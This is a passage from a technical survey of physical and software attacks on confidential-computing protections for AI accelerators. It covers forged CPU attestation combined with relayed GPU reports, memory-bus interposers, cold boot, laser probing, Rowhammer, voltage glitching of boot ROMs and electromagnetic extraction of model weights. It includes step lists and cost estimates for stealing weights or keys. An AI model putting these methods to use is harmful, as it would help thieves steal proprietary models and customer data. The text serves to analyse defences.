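### Related attacks that need no interposer

Intel and AMD offer no patch, so Chuang and colleagues expect interposers to remain viable for the foreseeable future. Sakurai, writing in September 2026, considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix. Two other studies suggest that guarding the building would not entirely remove the underlying problems.

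Deterministic encryption can leak to software as well. The Heracles attack by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) uses the hypervisor's ability to move a CVM's encrypted pages in memory on AMD's SEV-SNP. The CPU re-encrypts each page for its new address, and the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. By choosing where pages go, the attacker can test guesses about their contents by comparing ciphertexts. The team recovered cryptographic keys and user passwords this way. They also used the victim's access patterns to narrow the leak from whole blocks to single bytes, which are easier to guess because each has only 256 possible values.

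Sakurai points out that Intel's attestation keys sit in main memory, where an interposer can get at them, and TEE.fail did not obtain AMD's equivalent. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) did, using a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. It first exploited a flaw in firmware decryption to run code on the security processor inside the CPU, then used weak access controls on the fuse controller to read a secret seed. AMD's chips derive their attestation keys from this seed and the firmware version, so a person who has the seed can presumably sign as a fully updated chip. Milan is an older generation than the EPYC 9634 in the H100 server that Gu and colleagues examined, so the result does not necessarily apply to that server. But if a verifier accepts many kinds of CPU, an attacker can target the weakest one it accepts.

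### Passing GPU attestation without the protected GPU

These attacks don't break anything NVIDIA makes. The GPU's secret identity key stays in its fuses, and its attestation report remains genuine. But the report describes a GPU without identifying the CVM it serves.

In an honest deployment, software inside the CVM makes the connection. The NVIDIA driver there checks the GPU, agrees on session keys with it and sends it work. The remote customer sees none of this directly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes what the customer does see, a TDX quote for the CVM together with an NVIDIA report for the GPU. The customer trusts that the two belong together because the quote proves that the right software is running and that software would have refused a false GPU. A forged quote removes the basis for that inference:

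1. The attacker extracts the provisioning key from an Intel server. This server need not be in a data center or have a GPU.
2. With the stolen key, the attacker signs a quote for a CVM running exactly the software that the customer expects. No such CVM exists.
3. The attacker obtains an attestation report from a genuine NVIDIA GPU in another computer, where confidential mode really is on.
4. The customer's verifier receives both documents. The first has a valid chain of certificates to Intel and the second has one to NVIDIA, and all the measurements match.
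5. The customer sends data or keys, and the work runs on an ordinary machine where the attacker can read everything.

A fresh random number in the verifier's request prevents an attacker from replaying an old report, but the attacker can still relay the number to the distant GPU and return its response.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the relay with dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running containers in TDX machines. They presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, which broke the guarantees of two applications, one that hosts Jupyter notebooks (interactive programming documents) and one that provides a front end for a language model. Both workloads passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

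Tying the GPU report to the CPU's quote would help, and some systems do this. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a service that places the GPU report inside the TDX quote, and Intel (2026) offers a service that checks both in one workflow. But an attacker who can forge the quote can also choose its contents, so nesting the report stops the relay only while the CPU's key is secret.

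The notebook attack would probably extend to model weights, though no one has published such a theft. A hostile operator already has the encrypted weights and lacks only the key, which the key broker in NVIDIA's design releases once the CPU and GPU evidence passes. With a stolen Intel key, the operator could send the broker a forged CPU quote and a relayed GPU report, receive the key to the weights and decrypt the file without probing the GPU's memory or running the model. The theft would fail against a broker that releases keys only to CPUs on a list of known machines. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists or proof of a machine's location, and several blockchain projects have begun to add them.

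Without such a list, the customer depends on Intel to revoke the stolen key. Sakurai observes that someone first has to report the compromise and that the vendor may then take time to act. If the attacker stays quiet, nobody has a reason to report the compromise.

### Reading weights on a genuine server

A list of approved machines does not stop an attacker who has physical access to one of them. The attacker could put an interposer on that machine's memory bus and wait for the weights to pass through the CVM on their way to the GPU.

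Weights are a poor target for TEE.fail's method. If each weight takes up 16 bits, a 16-byte block holds eight of them and has far too many possible values for a dictionary. The CVM also writes each block of weights only once or a few times, so an attacker sees little repetition. In Sakurai's threat model, interposer attacks expose protected memory in plaintext. That is a sensible assumption for a defender, but the TEE.fail demonstrations don't establish it for high-entropy data such as weights.

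Keys are a better target, because they are short and the software uses them in calculations that may leak. The private key that the researchers took from Secret Network's software was for an elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman exchange. The NVIDIA driver and the GPU use the same kind of exchange to create the session keys for the PCIe link. If the driver's calculation leaves similar traces in memory, an attacker who recorded both the memory bus and the PCIe link on the same machine might recover the session keys and decrypt the weights in transit. This is conjecture, because it depends on details of the driver's code and timing that nobody has publicly tested.

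An attacker who got inside the CVM by any route would also be better placed to exploit flaws in the GPU itself. Gu and colleagues list published flaws in NVIDIA GPUs, including cache leaks, code injection and poor isolation between users of a shared chip. Exploiting these flaws typically requires running code on the same GPU as the victim, which confidential mode normally prevents but a compromised CVM would allow.

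### Interposers on PCIe and NVLink

PCIe encryption resists interposers much better than memory encryption does. Each message has its own initialization vector, so an eavesdropper sees no repeated ciphertexts to put in a dictionary. An active interposer could still corrupt or delay messages, but this would only cause a denial of service.

Link encryption and memory encryption differ because they need to keep different amounts of state. A link carries each message once, so the two ends only need to count messages. Memory may hold a block for days before anyone reads it back, so encrypting each write differently would require a separate counter for every block and a way to stop an attacker from rolling the counters back. For a terabyte of memory, this would add a great deal of storage and traffic.

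*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100's protection covers commands and GPU programs as well as data, and that it is meant to keep out physical attackers. Nertney and Mandakolathur explicitly present IDE, the newer hardware link encryption, as a safeguard against physical attacks on the link. Both sources are describing the design. Gu and colleagues say only that encryption makes it "more challenging" to reconstruct a model from bus traffic, as Hermes and similar attacks did before confidential mode. No published interposer has defeated the encryption.

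Hopper does not encrypt NVLink, so a customer whose model needs several H100s has to accept plaintext between the GPUs or, as *Confidential LLM Inference* notes, send encrypted traffic through the host, which is much slower. Blackwell encrypts NVLink. The same paper says Blackwell's B100 also encrypts HBM, but it could not test one in confidential mode. The later account by Jain and colleagues, who describe HBM as plaintext, is more convincing.

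An NVLink interposer on a Hopper server would mostly capture intermediate results, the numbers that GPUs pass to one another while they process a prompt. These reveal more about the customer's data than about the weights. In principle, an observer could recover weights too, because the central step of most layers multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, and enough matching inputs and outputs would make it possible to solve for the matrix. For a list of 4,096 numbers, that would take at least 4,096 independent pairs, which a busy server would produce quickly. Rounding errors and the way the software divides the work between GPUs would complicate the calculation.

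No published interposer on any bus has read weights out of a GPU, and nobody appears to have published one for NVLink, whose signals are faster and harder to tap than those of a memory bus with removable modules. Hopper's security on this link therefore depends on how hard it is to tap, much as the memory bus's security did when researchers estimated that tapping it would cost $170,000.

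## Could an attacker read weights from the GPU's own memory or die?

No published experiment has shown an attacker physically reading model weights from a GPU's HBM or die. The weights are in plaintext there, so their safety depends on how hard it is to get into the package. That difficulty varies with the method of entry and with whether the attacker reaches the GPU before or after the weights are loaded.

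### Why HBM is harder to tap than a memory module

A DDR5 module has 64 data lines, plus some for error correction, and plugs into a socket whose contacts are 0.85 millimeters apart. The interposers in WireTap and TEE.fail fit between a module and its socket. HBM has no socket; solder joints called microbumps, roughly 55 micrometers apart, attach each stack to the package's silicon interposer. Wires run a few millimeters through that interposer, underneath the chips, to the GPU die. A cooler covers the whole package, and some products have a metal lid in between.

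JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, specifies 1,024 data lines per stack up to HBM3 and 2,048 for HBM4. Peter_Brosdahl's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Mining Card Tested* lists a 4,096-bit memory bus, consistent with four active stacks, for a cryptocurrency-mining card with the same chip as NVIDIA's A100. With eight stacks each, a Blackwell B200 has 8,192 data lines and a Rubin GPU, which uses HBM4, has 16,384.

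Each memory line carries about 2.9 gigabits per second on the mining card, 7.8 on Blackwell and 10.7 on Rubin, calculated by dividing each GPU's memory bandwidth by its number of lines. Server DDR5 commonly runs at 4.8 to 6.4, so the number and size of the lines matter more than the speed of each one. HBM3 transmitters also swing the signal by only about 0.4 volts and have to drive only a very short wire, so the electrical load of a probe could corrupt the data the attacker wants to record.

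Jain and colleagues point out that an attacker can combine partial captures, because a server keeps rereading the same weights. But a tap on 64 of Blackwell's 8,192 lines would pick up less than 1% of the bits, so the attacker would need 128 such taps, on one GPU or on several with the same contents, to cover every line.

### Opening the package

Commercial laboratories can already remove a memory stack from a GPU package and map its structure. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes extracting a 12-layer Micron HBM3E stack from a Blackwell Ultra accelerator, X-raying it, cutting cross-sections and removing it layer by layer. This analysis destroys the stack, and TechInsights, which was studying how Micron built the part, reports no recovery of data.

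Tapping the wiring is much harder because the GPU must still work afterwards. Gu and colleagues rate the risk of ruining the chip as high. This is plausible, but they base it on a description of the packaging and cite no experiments or measured failure rates.

An attacker who opens a GPU while it holds weights must keep it powered and cooled, usually under heavy load. This severely constrains an intruder who reaches the server after the model has loaded. It constrains a hostile operator much less, because the operator can modify the GPU in a laboratory while it holds no secrets, test it, and install it before the customer arrives. Attestation would not reveal the change. However, the GPU would have to keep running with taps in its package, and nobody has publicly shown that this is possible.

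### Cooling the memory before its charge fades

HBM is a form of DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory controller has to refresh every cell many times a second. But most cells hold their value far longer than the refresh period, and cold slows the leak further. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) recounts the classic result that a chip cooled to −50 °C with a can of compressed air kept 99.9% of its data for minutes without power.

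In a cold boot attack, the attacker exploits this by either moving the chilled memory to another machine or restarting the same machine with software that copies whatever data remains. *Dataplant* (2019) identifies these as the only known methods, and mentions no technique, including X-rays, that could measure the charge in the cells directly.

In *DeepFreeze* (2021), Won, Chatterjee and colleagues stole a neural network from a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, that was feeding models to an Intel accelerator stick. The models were encrypted in storage, but the Pi had to decrypt them in its main memory. The team chilled the memory with an air duster, restarted the Pi from their own memory card and copied the contents, using less than $10 of equipment. They recovered the architecture completely and the weights with an error rate of 0.04%, and the copies lost at most 0.5% accuracy. Recovery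 fell from 99.96% at −30 °C to 99% at −20 °C and 62% at −10 °C.

Weights are also unusually easy to repair. In a trained model they typically lie between −5 and 5, so a corrupted value of several million is obviously wrong and the thief can replace it. At the higher error rates seen in earlier cold boot attacks, the stolen models lost up to 70% of their accuracy. Won and colleagues reduced the loss to below 10% by training the models further, without the original training data. These models were small, and repair would probably be harder for a large language model with weights compressed to four or eight bits, because fewer errors would produce an implausible value.

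Neither route transfers easily to a GPU. To get past NVIDIA's memory lock, an attacker using the restart route would first have to subvert the GPU's startup. For the other route, the attacker would have to detach a stack held to its package by thousands of solder joints. Heat is the usual way to loosen solder, but it also makes the charge fade. The attacker would then need a working connection to the stack's microbumps within minutes. Memory manufacturers have equipment that makes temporary contact with finished stacks for testing, so a state with its own HBM industry would be better placed than a university group. No public experiment has measured how much data survives in an HBM stack after removal from a GPU.

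### Test and repair ports

HBM stacks have interfaces that ordinary computing does not use. One is a test port that follows the IEEE 1500 standard, which a manufacturer can use to check the stack and reroute a broken data line to a spare one. Another is a set of contacts that gives the memory maker direct access during production. In principle, an attacker could use an interface that reads memory cells for testing to read weights, without having to tap a thousand lines.

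It is unclear whether anyone could use HBM's test ports on a finished GPU. The production contacts lie underneath the stack, and the GPU die probably controls the test port. Confidential mode blocks the GPU's debugging port, which would plausibly prevent outside access. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to recover data through HBM test ports, on a GPU or anywhere else, so this is the least understood of the routes. NVIDIA could clarify it by documenting what confidential mode does to the ports.

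### Reading the die through its back

Metal wiring covers the front of a modern chip, so engineers who look for faults examine it from the back. Silicon is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength above 1 micrometer, so engineers can focus a laser through it onto an individual transistor and measure the reflection, which changes slightly with the transistor's electrical state. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) notes that failure-analysis laboratories around the world have the equipment to do this.

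GPU makers mount the die face down, with its back towards the cooler. According to *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), chips mounted this way need no polishing before optical probing, so the method can count as non-invasive. It is therefore less likely to destroy the chip than any route through the packaging. But the attacker must remove the cooler, and a busy GPU overheats almost immediately without one.

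Ordinary optical probing also needs a signal that repeats. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) explains a variant without this requirement, called laser logic state imaging. The attacker stops the chip's clock, which freezes every stored bit, and then varies the supply voltage at a known frequency. Laser reflections that vary at the same frequency reveal the state of the transistors.

Secure chips try to keep attackers from reading secrets off the die by erasing their keys when the clock stops, but two recent attacks defeat that defense. *Chypnosis* (2025) rapidly dropped the supply voltage to about half its normal level, which stopped the clock before the chip could react but left the data in place. The researchers then read secrets from a 28-nanometer programmable chip with a commercial laser microscope. *Chypothermia* (Khojasteh Dana, Butler and colleagues, 2026) cooled chips to −196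 °C, where the analog circuits that generate and monitor the clock failed but the digital circuits kept their contents. The method worked on 28- and 16-nanometer chips, and it stopped a version of OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, without triggering key erasure. According to the paper, suitable laser tools rent for a few hundred dollars an hour.

These results weaken the argument that a live machine must keep running or lose its secrets. A chip in this frozen state also gives off little heat, so an attacker could leave the cooler off. But the results help an attacker much less in reading the weights. When the die stops, its memory controller normally stops refreshing the HBM, and the weights start to fade. That leaves the contents of the die's own memory. The main cache of an H100 holds 50 megabytes, compared with 80 gigabytes of HBM, so a perfect snapshot of it would contain about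 0.06% as much data.

Keys are a more realistic target than the weights themselves, because keys are small and a single one can unlock everything. For example, an attacker who read a session key from the die could decrypt a recording of the PCIe traffic that carried the weights. Nobody has tried this on a GPU. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026) describes Volt Boot, a related attack on embedded devices that recovers the contents of processor caches, so keeping a key on the chip is no longer enough alone to protect it.

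The strongest objection is that the features of AI accelerators may be too small for laser probing. These chips use processes of the 5-nanometer class or finer, and *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) argues that laser probing at 28 nanometers will not carry over to the newest chips because diffraction limits its resolution. The smallest laser spot is roughly the wavelength divided by twice silicon's refractive index of about 3.5, which gives about 190 nanometers for light of 1.3 micrometers. A memory cell in a 5-nanometer process is only about 150 nanometers across, so neighboring cells blur together. Attackers can sometimes separate the blurred signals statistically, but they must also find the right registers in a design that NVIDIA does not publish. Both obstacles are serious, but there has been no public test of either on an AI accelerator.

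### Cutting into the die

A focused ion beam can cut and deposit material on a chip at nanometer scale. An attacker can use one to expose a buried wire for a probe, or to rewire a circuit and disable a protection. Tangem's *How Hard Is It to Hack a Secure Chip?* recounts the best-known case, in which Christopher Tarnovsky defeated a certified Infineon security chip in 2010 after months of work. Ella Rose, writing from memory on a cryptography question-and-answer site, says that a used machine costs about $500,000 to buy or about $400 an hour to rent, and that the work destroys many sample devices. Both accounts are second-hand, but in both, one skilled person works slowly through many chips.

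Modern accelerators are harder to attack this way. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) notes that below 7 nanometers, a chip's features are smaller than most common ion-beam editing tools can resolve, though a state laboratory might own better machines. An ion beam also gives access to only a handful of wires, so it is far better suited to stealing a 256-bit key than hundreds of gigabytes of weights. The keys in the GPU's fuses are a separate target, and the most valuable one for forging attestation.

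### Does the risk of ruining the chip protect the weights?

Losing the GPU matters to an attacker stealing weights only if it happens before they extract the data. An attacker who removes a chilled memory stack from the package has already accepted that loss.

Chips to practice on are also cheap. In *All GB/s without FLOPS*, niconiconi reports second-hand prices of $400 to $500 in China for the CMP 170HX, a mining card with the A100's chip and HBM2e memory. Ten would cost at most $5,000. Antipov (2026), in *Один провал напряжения против заводской защиты NVIDIA*, describes a researcher who studied ten of them before unlocking disabled parts of the chip. These cards are useful for learning to handle the package and its memory, but the A100's generation predates confidential computing, so a state would have to buy an H100 or a Blackwell to rehearse an attack on one.

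A low success rate might not protect a model from a state. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which needs at least four GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each. If it is split across four, one success yields a quarter of the model. If each attempt uses up one GPU and succeeds with probability p, and the operator can tell which quarter each GPU holds, copying the whole model takes an average of 4/p attempts. At a 5% success rate, that is 80 GPUs, which would cost $3.2 million at an assumed $40,000 each, a small sum for a state. The customer might notice 80 failures, but a large fleet has failures all the time and the operator could spread them out.

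The calculation depends entirely on p, which nobody outside classified programs knows and which may be zero for some routes. But it shows that the attacks being risky is not enough reason to exclude them. Excluding them is safe only if they are infeasible even after long practice.

Estimates from AI governance research can mislead here. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical attacks by one of its more capable tiers of attacker as "realistic but still selective rather than industrial". That is reassuring if the goal is to stop a country from removing usage limits from thousands of chips, since each chip needs its own attack, but a selective attack is enough for a thief, who needs only one copy of the weights.

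A better reason to doubt that states will attack HBM soon is that they have easier options. An operator who can cheaply extract a CPU's attestation key has little reason to spend years learning to open GPU packages. This protects HBM only while CPUs remain easy to attack.

### What Rowhammer shows about GPU memory

Researchers have successfully attacked GPU memory through software. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of DRAM so rapidly that neighboring rows lose charge and some of their bits flip. The attacker needs to run code on the GPU but doesn't need physical access to the machine. Three papers from the University of Toronto describe such attacks on the RTX A6000, a workstation GPU whose GDDR6 memory is in separate chips on the circuit board.

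| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte | Error correction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Off | One flip cut the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56 to 80% |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Off | Read and write access to all GPU memory, then control of the host |
| GPUThor (2026) | About 114,000 | Off for the count, on for the attack | Control of the host despite error correction |

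*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) flipped the most significant bit of a weight's exponent, which turns a small number into an enormous one. The attack damages the model but does not reveal its weights.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) went further by flipping bits in page tables, which determine the physical memory each program may use. NVIDIA GPUs keep these tables in the same memory as user data. A flipped bit made one of the attacker's own entries point to another page table, which the attacker could then rewrite at will. The team leaked secret keys from NVIDIA's cryptographic library and the weights of a language model. They also cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero by changing a single branch in a mathematics library's code.

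NVIDIA's recommended defense is error-correcting code, which stores extra bits that let the memory repair one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) defeated this defense in *GPUThor*. Across four GPU models, they found 387 double flips and two triple flips with error correction off. With it on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour. The GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting such an error, long enough for the attack to use the corrupted page table. Preparation took about four days and the final stage less than two minutes.

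These Rowhammer attacks have not worked on HBM in a GPU. The team found no flips on an A100 with HBM2e in 2025 or on an A30 with HBM2 in 2026. However, *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips* (Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues, 2023) reported flips in a real HBM2 chip, with error rates that differed by up to 79% between channels. It also reported an undisclosed defense that the chip activates during refresh. The negative results on GPUs may therefore reflect good defenses or attack patterns that do not yet suit HBM. HBM3 adds error correction inside the memory chips, but GPUThor predicts that it will remain vulnerable to multi-bit flips.

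The operator of a GPU in confidential mode cannot use Rowhammer directly, because only the customer's virtual machine can run programs on that GPU. But Rowhammer attacks show that the access controls protecting plaintext HBM depend on page tables in the GPU's memory. The error correction guarding those tables can repair accidental errors but cannot detect deliberate forgery. An attacker able to write to HBM through its wiring could therefore store a false entry with a matching error-correcting code, and the GPU would accept both.

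## Can fault injection or leaked signals defeat the GPU's root of trust?

Opening a GPU package is likely to ruin the chip. Fault injection and physical side channels usually leave it working, because they act through its power supply or pick up signals it gives off. Researchers have used both on NVIDIA's smaller chips. Fault injection gave them secret keys and control of the boot process, while side channels have so far revealed only small pieces of models. Nobody appears to have published either kind of attack on an H100, Blackwell or Rubin GPU in confidential mode.

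### How a fault gets past a signature check

A chip starts by running its boot ROM, code that the manufacturer fixed in the silicon. The ROM loads the next program from a flash memory chip on the circuit board. Anyone who can touch the board can rewrite that flash, so the ROM has to check what it loads. A typical check has four steps:

1. The ROM reads a public key and the next program from flash.
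2. It hashes the public key and compares the result with a hash stored in the ROM, which shows whether the key is the manufacturer's.
3. It uses the key to verify the manufacturer's signature on the program.
4. If both tests pass, it runs the program. Otherwise it stops.

An attacker cannot feasibly forge the signature without the manufacturer's private key. But when the processor checks the key or the signature, it briefly holds the result in a register, then uses a branch instruction to either run the program or stop. If the processor skips that instruction or reads the wrong value, it may run a program with an invalid signature or accept the attacker's key as the manufacturer's.

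Faults occur when a chip runs outside the conditions its designers planned for. Signals must pass through a chain of transistors before the next tick of the clock. When the supply voltage drops, transistors switch more slowly, some signals arrive late and the chip stores a wrong value. If the drop is short enough, it corrupts only a few instructions and the processor keeps running. Shortening one clock cycle has the same effect. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil induces currents in the wiring beneath it, and a laser pulse makes the transistors it hits conduct. Lasers and electromagnetic pulses can target one part of a chip more accurately than a voltage drop can, but they need more sophisticated equipment (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021, *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*).

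Most attempts fail, but a failure usually costs the attacker only a restart, so the equipment can keep trying until one attempt works.

### Published attacks on boot checks

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) attacked the AMD Secure Processor, a small core inside AMD's CPUs that manages the keys of encrypted virtual machines (SEV) and signs their attestation reports. The attackers put their own public key in the flash and dropped the voltage while the boot ROM was checking it. The ROM then accepted the key, along with any firmware signed with the matching private key. The attack worked on all three generations of AMD server CPU that supported SEV at the time, and the equipment cost about $42.

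The researchers then installed firmware that ignored a customer's ban on debugging, which let them decrypt the virtual machine's memory. The customer's attestation check would still pass, because the firmware does not change the report's measurement of the virtual machine.

Bittner and colleagues attacked NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a chip used in Tesla's Autopilot and Mercedes-Benz infotainment systems. Its boot ROM contains a hidden loader for factory testing, which runs any program it receives without checking a signature. Fuses disable the loader in finished products. The researchers disturbed the chip's voltage as it checked the fuse setting, which made it start the loader anyway. They then ran their own program with the highest privileges and read out the boot ROM and the keys that protect NVIDIA's next-stage bootloader.

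Two newer cases are less well documented. Vulners' *Physical Attacks Leading to Bypass of ASP Boot ROM Secure Boot* reproduces an AMD bulletin about a voltage attack on the Secure Processor in the Ryzen 8600G, a desktop chip of the later Zen 4 generation. The other case, the closest to a data-center GPU, involves the CMP 170HX, the mining card with the A100's chip. A researcher unlocked disabled parts of the card with a single voltage dip, judging by the title of Antipov's article. Unlocking those parts is a much smaller achievement than extracting a key.

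| Chip | What the fault defeated | Reported success | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC, Zen 1 to Zen 3 | Check that the firmware key is AMD's | 0.13 to 0.20% of attempts, with an average wait of 13.5 to 46.5 minutes | Control of the Secure Processor, identity keys extracted |
| NVIDIA Tegra X2 | Check that factory test mode is off | First success after about eight hours of searching, later ones in under 10 seconds | Boot ROM and keys extracted |
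| AMD Ryzen 8600G, Zen 4 | Secure boot | No figure | Code running on the Secure Processor |
| NVIDIA CMP 170HX | Factory lock on parts of the chip | No figure | Disabled parts unlocked |

### What carries over to a data-center GPU

An H100 also starts from a ROM that NVIDIA cannot change after manufacture. Whoever runs the server controls its power and can restart it at will. Buhren and Krachenfels note that their equipment fits inside a standard server case and could repeat the fault at every start.

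NVIDIA reproduced the Tegra X2 attack and told Bittner and colleagues that all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. The researchers found most of the known software defenses in leaked boot code for an updated Tegra X1. NVIDIA has also applied for a patent on a circuit in which parts of a chip with separate power supplies monitor each other for voltage drops. The H100 probably has similar defenses, but NVIDIA's threat model does not make clear whether fault injection is in scope.

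The H100 also appears to check its first firmware twice on systems that have a separate Microchip security chip. Gu and colleagues cite an NVIDIA engineer's description of the boot order, which starts with this chip. Both the chip and the boot ROM of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor verify that processor's firmware. A physical attacker might be able to bypass the Microchip chip, which is outside the GPU, but would still have to defeat the boot ROM's check inside the GPU.

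Repeating a check makes an attack much less likely to succeed. If a single fault succeeds 0.2% of the time and a chip tests the signature twice, two independent faults both succeed about once in 250,000 attempts. At the 1,100 attempts an hour that Buhren and Krachenfels managed, success would take nine or ten days on average. With a third check, it would take about 13 years. Two checks would slow an operator but not stop them, unless the chip also detects the disturbance or limits the number of attempts.

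No known defense covers every kind of fault. Buhren and Krachenfels warn that some voltage drops might cause an error without triggering a detector. Moving the voltage regulator into the chip would not prevent faults caused by electromagnetic pulses.

A boot attack also requires a restart, which erases the memory of a GPU in confidential mode, so an intruder could not use one to read weights the GPU already holds. The attacker has to control the chip before the customer sends the weights, which is much easier for the operator than for an intruder.

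### Reading the secrets in the fuses

An attacker who runs code early enough in the boot process may be able to read the fused secret behind a chip's identity keys.

AMD expected firmware bugs to leak keys, so SEV-SNP ties the signing key to the firmware version. In simplified form, the chip starts from a fused secret for version 255, the highest possible, and hashes it once for each step down to the current version v:

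secret for version v = hash applied (255 − v) times to the fused secret

If version 4's secret leaks, an attacker can hash it once to get version 3's secret, but can't get version 5's because nobody can feasibly reverse the hash. Customers can then require version 5 or later. The real scheme repeats this for several firmware components.

Buhren and Krachenfels defeated the scheme by labeling their own program as version 255. The boot ROM gave it the secret for that highest version, which let them derive valid keys for every possible firmware version, so a firmware update could not block the attack.

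One proposed defense derives the secret from a hash of the firmware's code instead of its version number, so that substituted firmware would receive only a secret specific to itself. NVIDIA's design resembles this, since the H100's Attestation Key also depends on firmware measurements. But this approach would protect the GPU's identity only if the boot code hides the fused secret before running any replaceable firmware, and if the customer's verifier can tell from the key's certificate which firmware the key belongs to. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether either condition holds.

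A chip can expose its secrets if the step that hides them fails. Bittner and colleagues report that several researchers used voltage drops on the Tegra X1 to skip the instruction that makes its boot ROM unreadable. On the X2, the normal boot process hides the keys stored in fuses, but the factory loader started before that step and left them readable.

Some chips keep keys where no code can read them. Buhren and Krachenfels could not read the root key that encrypts AMD's Zen 3 firmware, but their program could still tell the chip to decrypt with it, which gave them the key they needed. This protection stops an attacker from copying a key off the chip, but not from using it there. Gu and colleagues report that only the SEC2 security processor can access the H100's Device Identity Key. If even code running on SEC2 cannot read the key, an attacker who took over SEC2 could sign false statements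 only while they had that GPU.

An attacker could also try to read the fuses with a microscope, since a programmed fuse differs physically from an unprogrammed one. They would have to remove the layers above the fuses and locate the fuses in an unpublished layout, and the chip might also store the secret in scrambled form. The attempt would probably destroy the GPU, but the attacker could still use any identity key they extracted. No one appears to have published such a reading from an NVIDIA data-center GPU.

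### One machine or many

Skipping a boot check exposes the data that one machine processes, but an extracted identity key can be used far from the chip it came from. AMD played down the 2021 attack, saying it needed physical access to a server, according to TechRadar's *Researchers contradict AMD claims that SEV keys can't be extracted remotely*. Buhren replied that an attacker could use any EPYC CPU. They could buy one, extract its key at home and forge attestation reports to access a virtual machine in a data center they had never entered.

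Stealing a GPU's signing key could expose the weights even if the CPU were completely sound. The attacker would connect a device that imitates a GPU to the server and have it sign with the stolen key. The NVIDIA driver in the customer's CVM would find a valid certificate chain, agree on session keys with the device and send it the weights. This is an inference from the published design, and nobody has shown a device that imitates enough of a GPU's startup to satisfy the driver. As with CPUs, a list of approved chips would not stop an operator who took the key from a listed chip.

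NVIDIA can revoke the certificate of a single GPU, which AMD could not do with the original SEV keys. But the attacker can then extract a key from another GPU. If the same method works on a whole generation, NVIDIA would have to either revoke every GPU of that generation, cutting off honest owners, or leave customers unable to tell genuine chips from fake ones. Buhren and Krachenfels concluded that customers had to consider remote attestation "broken" on all three generations of AMD CPU they tested.

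A leaked key does more damage if every chip shares it. Bittner and colleagues used the keys from one Tegra X2 to decrypt a bootloader that NVIDIA ships for all chips of that model. They also found signs that the boot ROM holds up to 63 keys, one for each manufacturer that buys the chip, for protecting secrets during production. NVIDIA cannot replace those keys in chips it has already sold. The H100's Device Identity Key is unique to each chip, so leaking one would do far less damage.

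### Recovering weights from electromagnetic signals

In a physical side-channel attack, the attacker measures the chip's power use or electromagnetic field during normal operation and looks for traces of the data. The attack does not change what the chip does.

A neural network layer multiplies each input x by a weight w and adds the product to a running sum s:

new s = old s + w·x

The chip uses more power when more bits change as the new sum overwrites the old one. Suppose the old sum is 5, or 0101 in binary, and the input x is 1. A weight of 1 gives 0110 and changes two bits, a weight of 2 gives 0111 and changes one, and a weight of 3 gives 1000 and changes three. An attacker who knows the inputs can predict the number of changed bits for every possible weight, then record the chip's field over many runs to get a set of recordings, called traces. The weight whose predictions correlate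 best with the traces is probably the right one. The attacker can then use it to calculate the new sum and move on to the next weight. The number of traces needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, so a correlation ten times weaker needs about a hundred times as many.

In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues were the first to extract weights from a GPU this way. They attacked two of NVIDIA's Jetson modules, small computers for devices such as cameras and drones, while the modules ran an image-recognition network. They needed to know the network's structure and have an identical device to practice on. According to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), the attack on the older module used about 15 million traces recorded over 10 days.

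*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Tensor Cores, the specialized matrix units that large models mainly use. A GPU runs threads in step, in groups of 32, and *BarraCUDA* had modeled the power use of a single thread. *Kraken* added up the predictions for all the threads that use the same weight, which strengthened the signal. It also combined several moments in a trace at which the same weight appears. This cut the number of traces needed for one weight to about 10,000.

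| Experiment | Target | Result | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano, 16-bit values | 9,564 parameters from two layers | Up to 20 million |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano, 8-bit weights | 316 weights from one layer | 300,000 on average, 3 million at most |
| *Kraken*, probe at the chip | Jetson Orin Nano, Tensor Cores | All 288 weights of one layer | 100,000 to 300,000 on average |
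| *Kraken*, antenna 1 meter away | RTX 4090 graphics card running a language model | Three weights tested; the correct value ranked 1st, 5th and 12th | 2 million |

The antenna result shows that weights can leak through a pane of glass, but it falls far short of stealing a model. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues assumed that they already knew the seven neighboring weights in each calculation and had only 5,106 candidates for the eighth. They consider the distant attack impractical for now.

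### Does this scale to a frontier model?

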